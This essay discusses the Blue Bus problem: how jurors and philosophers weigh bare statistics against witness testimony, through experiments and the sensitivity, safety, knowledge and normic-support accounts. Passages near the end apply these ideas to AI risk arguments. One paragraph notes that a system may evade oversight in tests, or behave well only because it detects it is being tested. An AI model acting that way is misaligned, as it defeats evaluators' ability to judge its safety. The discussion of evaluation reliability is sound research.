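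In another experiment, the defence lawyer suggested that a second bus might have driven through the scene and left its own tracks over the first set. Participants who read this were much less willing to rule against Blue, even though the official said there was no sign of a second set of tracks on the dog.

However, Tripp notes that direct measures of ease of imagining only partly explained the verdicts. The partial-match and complete-match versions may also differ in more than ease of imagining. In the wording that Niedermeier prints for his later experiments, the official in the partial-match version concludes that a Blue bus killed the dog, while the official in the complete-match version draws no conclusion. Wells's theory would predict the same difference in verdicts.

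Niedermeier's later experiments were small. In one, 72 psychology students read the partial-match case, and about half first read an explanation of how a passing vehicle can obscure the tracks. Of that half, 24% ruled against Blue, compared with 39% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Another experiment had 87 students. Among those who judged Blue first, 4 of the 19 who read about complete matches ruled against the company (21%), compared with 7 of the 11 who read about partial matches (64%). When students judged the Grey company first, the figures were 40% and 54%, and the difference was no longer significant.

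Niedermeier also describes an earlier experiment by other researchers that found a similar pattern outside the law. A child who likes chocolate chip cookies promises to take a cookie from the jar with his eyes closed, and comes back with a chocolate chip one. People were more suspicious that he had peeked when the jar held 1 chocolate chip cookie and 19 oatmeal cookies than when it held 10 chocolate chip and 190 oatmeal. The chance of drawing a chocolate chip cookie without peeking is 5% either way, but there are more ways to imagine it happening when the jar holds ten of them. If people treat ease of imagining as a sign of likelihood, a detailed story of how AI could cause a catastrophe may persuade them more than it should.

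### Later replications

*Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes, 2012) reported five experiments. The first and fourth repeated the basic comparison. In the fourth, base rates and a witness of known reliability led to very similar probability estimates but "radically different verdicts". In the third, adding a witness whose testimony had no value as evidence changed the verdicts but not the estimated probability that Blue was responsible.

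In the fifth experiment, changing the strength of the evidence changed both the participants' probability estimates and their verdicts, and the change in the estimates accounted for the change in the verdicts. Arkes and his co-authors conclude that probability is one of several things that determine a verdict.

Tripp, whom Arkes supervised, ran a smaller replication with 152 psychology students. She told them that a preponderance means more than 50% of the evidence and immediately gave them a multiple-choice question on what it means. A quarter got it wrong. Tripp excluded them, along with 22 who made more than one mistake in a recall check, which left 92. Misunderstanding the standard could explain some of the odd verdicts in experiments like these, but it can't easily explain why the type of evidence makes a difference.

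Among those 92 students, 44% of those who read about the logbook ruled against Blue, compared with 24% of those who read about the tyre tracks. These figures combine cases in which the evidence favoured Blue at 80% with cases in which it stood at only 40%. In the 80% cases, the logbook group gave a lower average probability than the tyre-track group, 69% against 77%, but ruled against Blue more often. The groups were too small for that difference in rulings to be reliable by itself. Even so, low probability estimates can't explain the tyre-track group's reluctance to rule against Blue, since its estimates were higher.

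### Thresholds in and out of court

The bus experiments all concern lawsuits. In *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025) tested how much evidence people want before they say yes to other kinds of question. They gave each of 5,468 online participants one short scenario and asked for a yes or no. Participants might have to decide whether Mark committed a crime, given DNA evidence with an 80% probability of being his, or whether a patient has a disorder. The strength of the evidence ranged from 20% to 100%. Some participants had no instruction about how sure to be, while others had to apply either the preponderance standard or proof beyond reasonable doubt.

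One answer reveals little about a person's threshold, but the answers of a large group trace a curve. As the evidence gets stronger, the share of people who say yes rises from a floor, L, to a ceiling, U. Curves of this kind have the general form

share saying yes = L + (U − L) × F(x),

where x is the strength of the evidence and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The threshold is the value of x at which half of the group says yes. If 40% of people said yes to evidence of 50% strength and 60% said yes to evidence of 60% strength, the threshold would be about 55%. For the written scenarios, Hartsough and her co-authors used each participant's own estimate of the strength of the evidence, so a person who doubted the printed figure would not distort the result.

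In a separate laboratory task, 72 people watched dots on a screen and judged whether some of them were moving together.

| Instruction | Legal scenarios | Non-legal scenarios | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 36% | 52% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61% | 52% | 65% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 83% | 66% | 71% |

Without instructions, people wanted much stronger evidence in legal scenarios than in the other written ones. But telling people to require proof beyond reasonable doubt raised the threshold in non-legal scenarios from 36% to 66%. Demanding that standard of proof in a debate about AI may therefore lead an audience to ask for more evidence than it otherwise would.

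Part of the gap between legal and non-legal scenarios came from the wording. The medical figure was the probability of the disorder itself, whereas the legal figure was the probability that the physical evidence came from Mark, which leaves some doubt that he committed the crime. When the researchers rewrote the legal scenarios to remove this difference, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Hartsough and her co-authors then tested whether people were stricter in legal cases because a wrong verdict seemed more serious. They told new participants what a yes answer would cost the person concerned, such as $10,000 or $100,000 in legal or medical expenses. Legal thresholds stayed higher than the others when the costs were equal. The threshold for a $10,000 legal cost even exceeded the thresholds for $100,000 costs in the other settings. Raising the cost tenfold had almost no effect within any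 setting, although another group clearly rated the larger costs as more severe.

The experiment made the cost of saying yes the same in the medical and legal scenarios, but the harm from wrongly saying no still differed. A patient whose disorder goes undetected may suffer badly, whereas a wrong no in a lawsuit does the defendant no harm. A rational threshold for saying yes depends on both the cost and the harm, so people may have had good reason to be stricter in the legal scenarios. However, people who were weighing these carefully should have responded to a tenfold increase in the cost.

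The researchers also didn't compare bare statistics with witness testimony. Their results show that people want stronger evidence in legal cases, but they don't show whether the Wells effect occurs outside legal cases.

### Bias or principle

Philosophers and psychologists have drawn opposite lessons from the Wells effect. Ross writes that psychologists have "empirically vindicated" the philosophers' intuition about bare statistics, while Tripp calls the same pattern a grave error that could produce unfair verdicts. The experiments show that many people outside philosophy share the intuition, but not whether it is correct, because a participant following a sound principle and one making a mistake would give the same answer.

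Some of the reluctance may have little to do with statistics. Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, ran four experiments on circumstantial evidence, from which a court has to infer the disputed fact. People were less willing to impose liability based on such evidence than on direct evidence, even after the researchers controlled for its statistical nature and for the probabilities people assigned. They call this an anti-inference bias. It can't fully explain the Wells effect, because the weigh-station logbook is circumstantial too. The attendant saw a bus ten minutes before the accident, and jurors must infer that it was the one that killed the dog.

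Zamir, Harlev and Ritov (2016) report seven further experiments in *New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence*. The reluctance was much weaker when people were granting a benefit instead of imposing liability. It did not grow with the severity of the penalty, and simple attempts to correct it failed. The researchers conclude that it mainly reflects people's views about what is right, not about how strong the evidence is. If so, it may matter less in decisions that blame nobody.

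Lawyers seem to share the anti-inference bias. *Biases in legal decision-making* (Teichman, Zamir and Ritov, 2023) compared prosecutors, defence lawyers, law students and laypeople, and found that the bias affected all four groups similarly. Professional experience did help with another bias, since an irrelevant number swayed the students and laypeople but not the practising lawyers. However, a far larger share of people accepted a bare 80% in Lord Leggatt's informal poll of a legal conference than in Wells's plain tyre-track version. The prosecutors in the 2023 study are the closest of these groups to policymakers, but the researchers tested them on legal decisions, where Hartsough and her co-authors found laypeople to be strictest.

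## Sensitivity, safety and knowledge

People prefer witnesses to market shares even when the probabilities are equal, so anyone defending that preference has to find something other than a higher probability that only the witness provides. Many philosophers look to the theory of knowledge, since people are just as reluctant to say that somebody knows something from the odds alone.

### Causes and guarantees

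Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses a taxi instead of a bus. A cab weaving across the road forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car, and her only evidence against Red Cab is that it operated 60% of the cabs in town that night. Thomson accepts that the probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident is 0.6, but she thinks the evidence lacks a causal connection with the fact in dispute.

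A witness who said that the cab looked red would supply such a connection, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. Thomson calls this backward-looking evidence. Evidence can also be forward-looking. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, that would help to explain why one of its cabs caused an accident. The evidence and the accident may also have a common cause. Suppose a red cab hit another parked car four blocks further on, and its driver was plainly drunk. His drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the taxis has none of these connections with the accident.

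Thomson does not object to numbers as such. Suppose a rejected job applicant alleges racial discrimination and shows that the racial mix of the employer's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population. She counts these figures as individualized evidence because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. She also points out that Betty Smith's evidence against Rapid Transit contained no statistics, and suggests that the court's real objection was the lack of a causal connection.

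Thomson appeals to luck to explain why a causal connection matters even though it need not make the claim any more probable. In her example, Tice and Simonson, acting independently, both shoot at Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that Tice fired it is .95. A jury that convicts Tice of murder has good reason to think him guilty, but Thomson says a correct verdict would be correct by luck.

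Thomson compares the jury with Alfred, who knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred ought to be 95% confident that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it, even if Bert does lose. Alice, however, knows that the ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub and that the organisers will draw the winner from the stubs, which guarantees that Bertha will lose. Thomson sympathises with the view that a just verdict requires a guarantee of this kind, and she thinks individualized evidence provides it.

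How sure you must be that you have a guarantee depends on the stakes. If a friend asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, remembering that you put some there this morning is enough to say yes. If relying on a wrong answer would cause the friend a terrible loss, you should get up and look. Thomson also counts the loss from failing to rely on something true. As with probability thresholds, weighing the two losses means that a criminal jury must be very sure it has a guarantee, while a civil jury need only think it more probable than not that it has one.

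Critics have attacked Thomson's appeals to both causes and guarantees. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, observe that a court may need expert testimony about mathematics, although a mathematical truth arguably causes nothing. They also imagine a stadium in which no spectator bought a ticket. The evidence against each spectator is still statistical, but at 100% it seems enough for a conviction. They argue that Thomson can reach that result only by making an exception for certainty.

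In *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, Gardiner discusses Oppy, who walks past a music venue, sees people slipping in through an open gate, and joins them. The venue sold 10 seats and 80 people attended, so the probability that any one of them gatecrashed is 87.5%. The number of gatecrashers helped cause Oppy's offence, so the statistic seems to be forward-looking evidence against him, yet it is no better a reason to convict him than to convict anyone else there. One reply is that the cause was that Oppy noticed the crowd, and that a court told about this would have evidence about Oppy himself.

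Gardiner also raises an objection that is harder to answer. If a defendant is innocent, his guilt never existed, so it can't have caused a mistaken witness's testimony. Thomson would then have to deny that the testimony was individualized evidence. But whether evidence is individualized or statistical surely doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty.

### What would have happened otherwise

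In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) replace the causal connection with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false.

Philosophers often make such claims precise by using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Let P be a claim and E the evidence for it. Then

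E is sensitive to P if E is false in the most similar possible worlds in which P is false.

The sensitivity condition explains a puzzle about lotteries. Suppose you hold a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You don't know that your ticket lost. Now suppose you hold a ticket with a one in a thousand chance, and the newspaper prints a different winning number. Newspapers make mistakes, so you might still have won, and we can stipulate that the chance of this is again one in a million. This time most people would say that you know you lost. Enoch and colleagues point to what you would have believed if you had won. You would still have thought you lost if you had only the odds to go on, but if you had checked the newspaper, you would probably have seen your number.

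The Blue Bus case works the same way. The company owns 70% of the buses and the witness is 70% reliable, so the two probabilities match. If the bus had been Red, the witness would probably not have said it was Blue, and the court would not have ruled against the company. But the company would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court willing to rely on market share would have ruled against it anyway.

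Sensitivity may also explain why courts sometimes make an exception and convict on a cold hit, even though a DNA match resembles statistical evidence. Enoch and colleagues argue that a match is sensitive, because if the defendant had not committed the crime, the police would in all likelihood not have found his DNA at the scene.

They claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, and do not insist that knowledge requires sensitivity. Their legal argument is about deterrence, since people have less reason to obey the law if courts will convict them on a statistic whatever they do. They do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake.

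### Objections and replies

Smith argues against sensitivity. Suppose that the witness in the Blue Bus case was hallucinating and the bus was Red. Her evidence is sensitive only if she would not have said "Blue" in the most similar world where the bus was not Blue. That world is the actual one, and she did say "Blue", so her evidence is insensitive. The same is true of all evidence for a false claim. If verdicts had to rest on sensitive evidence, no false verdict could be acceptable. Yet a court acts properly when it believes an unchallenged witness, even if she turns out to be wrong.

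A true verdict can raise the same difficulty. Imagine that the bus was Blue and the witness saw it clearly, but she has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her testimony is accurate but insensitive. Nobody in court knows about the grudge, so the judge has as much reason to accept her testimony as if she had no grudge.

Statistical evidence can be sensitive. Smith considers Joe, one of 100 people who carried televisions out of a looted store, 99 of whom were thieves. He supposes that Joe is guilty and stole on impulse when he saw the looting. If Joe had not stolen a television, he would have gone home without one, and the police would not have found him carrying one. So the evidence depends on his guilt, but it would still be wrong to convict him on it.

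If Joe is instead the one customer who paid, the same evidence is insensitive. A court would have to decide whether he was guilty before it could decide whether the evidence was sensitive, which is why Smith denies that sensitivity could serve as a standard of proof. Under such a standard, two courts could hear identical evidence against two defendants and have to reach opposite verdicts because of facts neither court had heard.

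Enoch and colleagues had anticipated the point about bad witnesses. They grant that misleading evidence can be insensitive, and note that lawyers discredit witnesses by showing that they would have said the same thing anyway. But statistical evidence, they say, is insensitive even when it is good. Smith replies that this idea of sensitivity "in the best cases" needs more work. If it means only that testimony can be sensitive under the right conditions and statistics cannot, Joe's case is a counterexample. He leaves open whether somebody could develop the idea differently.

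Gardiner gives another counterexample. A woman knows that one of two men is the father of her child, but the laboratory contaminates both DNA samples and can report only a 90% likelihood that Tom is the father. Gardiner thinks that if Tom is the father, the result is sensitive to that fact, but a court still should not rely on it.

Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, offer a more useful reply to cases like Joe's. Every counterfactual requires a decision about which facts to keep the same. If the defendant had been innocent, perhaps there would have been no crime and no trial, but that possibility is irrelevant to a juror at an actual trial. The juror should imagine the same trial, with little changed except that the defendant is innocent. For Joe, that presumably means he still has the television, which makes him the customer who paid. The evidence against him would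 be the same, so it is insensitive after all.

This reply rescues the verdict about Joe, but it has drawbacks. Enoch and Spectre accept that sensitivity cannot settle which facts to hold fixed, so they look for the version that explains why statistical evidence seems suspicious in all the cases where it does. That is a sensible way to describe an intuition, but a test adjusted to fit the intuition is weak evidence that the intuition is right. The reply also does not change the result for the witness with a grudge. This is compatible with their view, because they claim only that sensitivity explains people's reactions in central cases.

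### Safety

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that could easily have been wrong has a true but unsafe belief. To test for safety, we look at worlds close to the actual one in which the person still holds the belief, and check whether it is true there. To test for sensitivity, we look at the nearest world in which the belief is false, however remote it is.

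Enoch and Spectre discuss an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa that shows how sensitivity differs from safety. A man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and, a little later, believes it has reached the basement. He would still have believed this if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is insensitive. But bags hardly ever snag in this chute, so his belief seems safe, and it seems right to say he knows where the bag is.

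The legal scholar Michael Pardo defends safety in *Safety vs. Sensitivity* (2018) and argues that sensitivity has little effect on the value of legal evidence. In one of his examples, it is a crime to possess 500 grams or more of a drug. A chemist testifies that the defendant had over a kilogram, using a good method that overestimates by a gram or less. Pardo thinks that in the most similar innocent world, the defendant had just under 500 grams. The chemist would have reported a criminal amount there too, so the testimony would be insensitive even though it is good evidence.

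Enoch and Spectre answer that the world with the closest weight need not be the closest world. If the drug came in packets of 200 grams, the defendant would have had 400 grams. If dealing in less than a kilogram was not worth the risk, he would have had none. In either case, the chemist would have cleared him.

Pardo also uses safety to criticise correct verdicts. *Safety*, a book chapter, quotes his discussion of a jury that correctly concludes that a car in a video is the defendant's cab. The jury would have drawn the same conclusion about any of hundreds of other identical-looking cars. Pardo objects to the verdict mainly because the jury would have been wrong in a number of similar worlds.

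He argues that the witness in the Blue Bus case is safer than the market share. If Red buses caused ten accidents, a court that goes by market share will wrongly blame the Blue Bus company for all ten, whereas a court that follows a witness who is right 70% of the time should wrongly blame it for about three. But Enoch and Spectre point out that if Blue buses caused the ten accidents, the court that goes by market share will be right every time, and the court that follows the witness will be wrong about three times.

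A court does not know in advance which company caused an accident, so it has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose there are 100 accidents and Blue buses cause 70 of them. A court that always blames Blue makes 30 mistakes. A court that follows the witness mistakes 30% of the 70 Blue buses for Red and 30% of the 30 Red buses for Blue:

0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 21 + 9 = 30.

With the witness, the Blue Bus company wrongly pays nine times instead of 30, but an injured person wrongly loses a claim against it in 21 cases, so the total number of mistakes is still 30. This is no improvement in a civil dispute over money, where the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad.

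The main difficulty for safety is specifying which worlds are close and in how many of them a belief must be true. On a strict version, which Enoch and Spectre attribute to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a safe belief must be true in every nearby world. A witness who is right only 70% of the time could easily have been wrong, so a verdict based on her word fails this test, as does one based on market share. If we require truth only in most nearby worlds, a verdict based on market share may count as safe, and so may the belief that a lottery ticket will lose.

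Safety can also depend on facts that seem irrelevant to the puzzle. If the Red company had much stricter safety rules than the Blue one, an accident involving a Red bus would be a more remote possibility, and a verdict based on Blue's market share might be safe. Enoch and Spectre think the statistic would still seem suspicious. A belief can also be safe even though it was formed badly. If the defendant could hardly have been innocent, this is true of a dogmatic juror who would have convicted him regardless of the evidence.

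### The knowledge account

Other philosophers require a court to know that the defendant is guilty or liable. Knowledge in this sense must be more than a true belief held for good reasons. Smith retells an old example in which a walker sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the meadow. There is one, but it is hidden behind a hill. The walker's belief is true and reasonable, but the walker does not know that a sheep is there.

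The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge. A bare statistic leaves open the possibility that the defendant is an exception to it, and a juror who ought to take that possibility seriously does not know that the defendant is guilty. In civil cases, Moss requires only that the court know the defendant is probably liable. Gardiner has developed a related proposal in other work, based on the theory that a person knows something when the evidence rules out every relevant way it could be false. The proposal's results therefore depend on which possibilities are relevant. It gives the usual answer in the Blue Bus case only if a court must consider the possibility that another company's bus was responsible but may ignore the possibility that a witness hallucinated.

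Enoch and Spectre remark, in discussing safety, that market share seems to be enough for knowing that the bus was probably Blue. This is a separate problem for the civil version, because Moss has to deny the claim or accept that the Blue Bus company loses on market share alone.

False verdicts raise the same problem for knowledge as for sensitivity, because nobody can know something false. A court that convicts an innocent person on excellent but misleading evidence does not know that the person is guilty, though it may have done everything a court should. Smith thinks an acceptable verdict should be compared to a justified belief, which can be false, rather than to knowledge.

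Enoch and colleagues object to giving knowledge a legal value. They ask readers to choose between two systems of criminal courts for their children to live under. Courts in System A convict only when they know, or think they know, that the accused is guilty. System B has less respectable standards of knowledge but convicts fewer innocent people. They say choosing System A would be a kind of fetishism, because it would mean accepting more wrongful convictions for the sake of a philosophical virtue.

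Pardo replied that courts which convicted only when they *knew* would never convict anyone innocent, so System A could not be the less accurate one. Enoch and Spectre answer that he left out the words "or think that they know". Real courts have to act on what they think they know, and they can be wrong. Telling a court to convict only on knowledge therefore does not guarantee accuracy, and excluding good statistics may reduce it. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* also cites Allen's 2021 claim that the term "knowledge" is missing from large bodies of legal doctrine.

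A defender of the knowledge account can still argue that it may be wrong to blame a person without knowing that they did it, and that a conviction may be a form of blame. Enoch and colleagues mention this argument but think its supporters still have much to explain. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to require knowledge in decisions that blame nobody.

### Sensitivity and AI

These philosophers wrote about courts, lotteries and rubbish chutes. Applying sensitivity to AI is an inference from their definitions, and none of the works discussed here reports it as a result.

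The track-record argument fails this test, and the similar one that Wells thought jurors apply, because the count of harmless inventions would be the same even if AI were on course to cause a catastrophe. Likewise, a bus company's market share would be the same even if another company's bus had caused the accident.

The power-seeking argument has the same weakness when it is purely theoretical. Researchers developed it before today's systems existed, and it would be the same if those systems had turned out harmless. A critic who dismisses the track record because it would have been the same in any case should therefore dismiss this argument too.

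On Thomson's causal account, the power-seeking argument provides forward-looking evidence only if somebody finds that an AI system really does have an unintended goal. Such a goal could explain a catastrophe, as the drunken party could explain the taxi accident in her example, whereas the harmlessness of the steam engine explains nothing about AI. But the party in her example had actually taken place. Without a comparable finding about an AI system, the theoretical argument is more like the general observation that drunk drivers cause accidents.

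The track record could also gain a causal connection, as her hiring statistics did, if the same cause explained both the harmless record and the safety of AI. For example, people might reliably notice dangerous technologies and correct them in time. The argument would then need evidence that people do this and that it works on AI.

The sensitivity test does not apply to part of the power-seeking argument. If it is a matter of logic that resources help with most goals, that claim could not have been false, and it makes no sense to ask what the evidence would be if it were. Enoch and Fisher found the same problem with mathematical testimony and causes, but this does not make mathematics bad evidence. Other parts of the argument do need support from observation, because training might not produce unintended goals, and a system might not be able to act on them.

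Tests on actual systems can provide sensitive evidence. Researchers can give a system an opportunity to evade oversight and watch what it does. If the system tries to evade oversight in a well-designed test, the result is sensitive to the claim that it has that tendency, because a system without the tendency would probably have behaved differently. But if a system can tell that researchers are testing it, it may behave well whether or not it is dangerous, so its good behaviour is not sensitive to whether it is safe. A scenario so contrived that almost any system would misbehave in it also reveals little about the system being tested.

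### A catastrophe that has not happened

A test result may be sensitive to what a system is like now without being sensitive to whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose a system evades oversight in a test, and a catastrophe follows years later. Perhaps the test would have come out the same even if the catastrophe had not happened. A government might have stepped in later, or the developers might have been lucky.

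Sosa's rubbish chute example has this structure, because the man's evidence is about the start of a process (he dropped the bag) and his belief is about its end (the bag is in the basement). Enoch and Spectre note that whether his belief is sensitive depends on whether we keep the evidence fixed. If we do, the bag failed to arrive because it snagged, and he would still believe it was in the basement, so his belief is insensitive. If we let the evidence vary, the nearest world in which the bag is not in the basement may be one in which he never dropped it. He would not believe it was there in that world, so his belief would be sensitive.

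Neither choice works well for AI. If we hold everything up to the present fixed, no evidence of danger available today, however strong, can be sensitive to a later catastrophe. Even Alice's torn stub would be insensitive, though she seems to know that Bertha will lose. If we let the past vary, the nearest world without a catastrophe may be one in which nobody built the system, and the test result would be missing only because there was nothing to test.

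It makes more sense to apply sensitivity to the present facts a forecast depends on, such as whether a particular system deceives its developers. In the chute example, Enoch and Spectre similarly treat the belief that the bag is in the basement as insensitive, but not the belief that the man tried to send it there. To get from a fact about a present system to the probability of a catastrophe, a forecaster may have to use insensitive evidence, including base rates.

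Enoch and colleagues argue that insensitive evidence can be fit to act on, and if they are right, that objection is not serious. A deli's bad record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches, even for somebody who does not know that today's are bad. They suggest that people may not distrust statistics at all when making some decisions about precautions. Their argument about System A also applies here, since a policymaker who ignored an informative track record because it was insensitive would be giving up accuracy for a philosophical virtue.

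Insensitive evidence can still count in Bayes' rule through the prior odds, which both theoretical arguments and base rates can affect. Sensitivity is therefore more useful to a policymaker for deciding what evidence to gather next than for deciding what to discard. A test that a dangerous system would probably fail and a harmless one would probably pass could change the odds a great deal.

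## Normic support and what would need explaining

Martin Smith objects to sensitivity mainly because a court cannot tell whether its evidence is sensitive without first deciding who is guilty. His own proposal depends only on the evidence before the court. He considers what would need explaining if a verdict based on that evidence turned out to be wrong.

### The lottery ticket

Smith starts from the lottery puzzle that Enoch and his co-authors also discuss. You hold ticket 72 in a 100-ticket lottery with one winner. From the odds alone, you correctly believe that your ticket has lost, but you don't seem to know it. Some philosophers say your belief is still justified because it was 99% likely to be true. On their view, you are in the same position as the walker who mistook a disguised dog for a sheep but whose belief happened to be true.

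Smith thinks the two cases differ. The walker had good evidence but was unlucky in his surroundings. If the animal had been a sheep, the same evidence would have given him knowledge. With your ticket, the circumstances were already as favourable as they could be. The lottery was fair, the draw went as expected and the ticket lost, yet you still lacked knowledge. The fault must therefore lie in your evidence, and the problem is hardly that a probability of 99% is too low.

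Smith draws on the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's observation that winning a lottery is improbable but not abnormal. Some ticket has to win, and yours is as likely as any other. If it won, you would be surprised, but you wouldn't look for a special explanation. But if you seem to see a sheep in a meadow and there isn't one, something must explain the appearance, such as a disguise, a trick of the light or a hallucination.

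"Normal" therefore can't mean "frequent", since a win for ticket 72 is rare but still counts as normal. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, point to an everyday use of the word that fits better. A driver who turns the key, hears nothing and says "that's not normal" means that this seldom happens and also that there is a reason for it, perhaps a dead battery.

### Ranking worlds by normality

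Evidence E normically supports a claim P if E being true and P false would need more explanation than both being true.

A formal version uses possible worlds again, but it ranks them by how normal they are, not by how similar they are to the actual world. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. Let n(A) be the lowest rank of any world in which A is true. Then

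E normically supports P if n(E and not P) > n(E and P).

In the Blue Bus case, E is the company's 90% market share. A Blue bus causes the accident in some perfectly normal worlds where E holds, and another company's bus causes it in others. Both ranks are therefore 0, so E gives no normic support to the claim that a Blue bus caused the accident. Raising the share to 99.9% would not change either rank.

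Let E be the eyewitness's testimony. It is normal for her to say "Blue" when the bus was Blue, so the rank of that combination is 0. But any world in which she says "Blue" and the bus was Red also contains a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo, so its rank is at least 1. Her testimony therefore normically supports the claim that the bus was Blue. It does so even if she is mistaken, because abnormal things happen in the actual world, so its rank need not be 0.

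New evidence can remove the support. If the witness admits that she is prone to colour hallucinations, her being wrong no longer needs more explanation than her being right.

### The normic standard of proof

Smith proposes that a court should find against a defendant only if the evidence as a whole provides normic support for guilt or liability. He offers this as a necessary but not sufficient condition that a legal system could add to its existing probability thresholds, so it would never make a verdict against a defendant easier to obtain.

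Evidence can normically support a claim that is not very probable, which is a good reason to keep the thresholds. Psychologists have found many things that can distort an eyewitness's report. Each would explain a mistake, but there may be so many that one is quite likely to have happened. Smith thinks it would be highly questionable to convict somebody on such testimony, even though a mistake would still need explaining.

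In a later paper, *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, Smith connects the idea with reasonable doubt. Suppose security staff find unpaid goods in a man's bag as he leaves a shopping centre. Anyone who doubts his guilt needs a story, perhaps that somebody planted the goods or that they fell into his open bag when he bumped into a shelf. If nothing supports the story, the doubt looks unreasonable. Now suppose that 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard join in killing a guard, and the state tries one of the 100 at random. A juror who doubts this man's guilt needs no story, because the defendant could simply be the one who took no part.

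Smith calls a doubt of this kind passive and holds that a passive doubt is always reasonable, however improbable. If the court also applies a probability threshold of 95%, a doubt that comes with a story is reasonable too, as long as the story has a probability of at least 5%.

Smith concedes that Enoch and his co-authors have a fuller explanation of why the law should care about sensitivity, which they connect with deterrence. For normic support, Di Bello's *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* suggests an explanation based on fairness to the defence. A defendant can cross-examine an eyewitness to find out whether she lied or made a mistake. The Blue Bus company can't look for a comparable error, because its market share could be exactly as stated and another company's bus could still have caused the accident. It can offer other evidence, such as figures showing that its buses have few accidents,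 but it has lost one of its two lines of defence.

### DNA, fingerprints and coincidence

Smith's standard would block convictions that rest on a cold hit alone, although some courts have upheld them. An innocent person might match a crime-scene sample by chance, which needs no special explanation, as well as through a laboratory mix-up or DNA planted by an enemy. This is true even in the Tennessee case *State v. Toomes*, where the probability of a chance match was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion.

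Smith accepts this result. He notes that in 1992 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended using cold hits only to find suspects, although a second report dropped the advice four years later. The prosecution also needs only a little more evidence. If the suspect lied to the police about where he was, for example, his innocence would leave the lie unexplained, and the evidence as a whole could meet the standard.

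Di Bello argues that the difficulty applies much more widely. The belief that every fingerprint is unique has no scientific basis, so two people could share one by coincidence. An eyewitness could pick out an innocent man who happens to look like the culprit. If the mere possibility of coincidence defeats normic support, hardly any evidence of identity can provide it.

One remedy is to judge normic support relative to what the court has learned so far. Before cross-examination, a false DNA match would call for an explanation, so the match would normically support guilt. But suppose the defence investigates and rules out laboratory error, contamination and framing. Coincidence is then the only way the defendant could be innocent, so the match would lose its normic support when it is most convincing.

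To avoid that, Di Bello counts coincidence as an explanation. He argues that "the defendant and the culprit have the same DNA profile" explains why the match pointed to the wrong man, while "it just so happened that a Red bus did it" only repeats that the bus was Red. The contrast is less clear than he suggests. The Blue Bus company's lawyer could say that a Red bus was running late and took that street, which seems at least as informative as two people sharing a profile.

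Smith stands by his original account, but he mentions a weaker relation that DNA matches would satisfy. Evidence approximately supports a claim in the normic sense if there would *very probably* be a special explanation if the claim turned out to be false. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories wrongly report a match once in 10,000 tests, and that chance matches occur once in 10 million. About 99.9% of false matches would then have a special explanation. The prison yard evidence fails even this weaker test, since a prisoner's innocence would need no explanation. The drawback is that the account now relies on probability to distinguish DNA matches from other statistical evidence.

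### The student at the bullfight

All these cases assume that bare statistics never provide normic support. In 2020 the philosopher Michael Blome-Tillmann described a case where they seem to. *Legal Standards of Proof* (Silva, 2025) discusses that case in detail.

The organisers of a bullfight count 1,000 people in the seats but only 300 paid admissions. They sue Luis, who appears in a photograph of the stands. Activists against bullfighting have claimed responsibility for the gatecrashing. Luis is a 22-year-old political science student. Surveys aside from his own case show that 86% of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis gatecrashed, he was presumably protesting, whereas it would be puzzling if he had paid to attend. Blome-Tillmann concludes that the statistics normically support the claim against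 Luis, but it would be wrong to hold him liable on the basis of them.

One reply is that Luis's presence needs an explanation whether he paid or gatecrashed. A protest is easier to think of than a taste for bullfighting or an invitation from somebody he fancies, but that doesn't mean his paying would need more explanation. Silva builds a case that avoids this reply. Luis belongs to a family that has protested at almost every bullfight for 15 years. Security guards know all their faces and almost always turn them away, and the family almost always gatecrashes instead. Luis has never attended before. If he paid, his getting past the guards and the cashiers needs an explanation. Luis says that he wore a hat and glasses and wanted to see for himself what his family objected to.

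Silva thinks the evidence normically supports the claim that Luis gatecrashed, but that a court should not hold him liable on the basis of his family. He therefore asks for a narrower kind of normic support. His example is his mother, who almost always locks her car when she parks. If she left it unlocked today, there must be a reason, such as being in a hurry or pressing the wrong button. She intends to lock the car, and acting on one's intentions is part of functioning properly as an agent, just as pumping blood is part of functioning properly as a heart. Silva calls such a tendency a goal-directed disposition. A fair lottery machine's tendency not to pick number 12 isn't goal-directed, because the machine isn't defective when it does pick it.

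Silva's repaired standard requires normic support to come from knowledge of a goal-directed disposition. Eyewitness testimony meets this standard because people have a goal-directed disposition to see correctly. Luis's family history doesn't, since it shows only that he was likely to acquire a disposition to protest, not that he has one.

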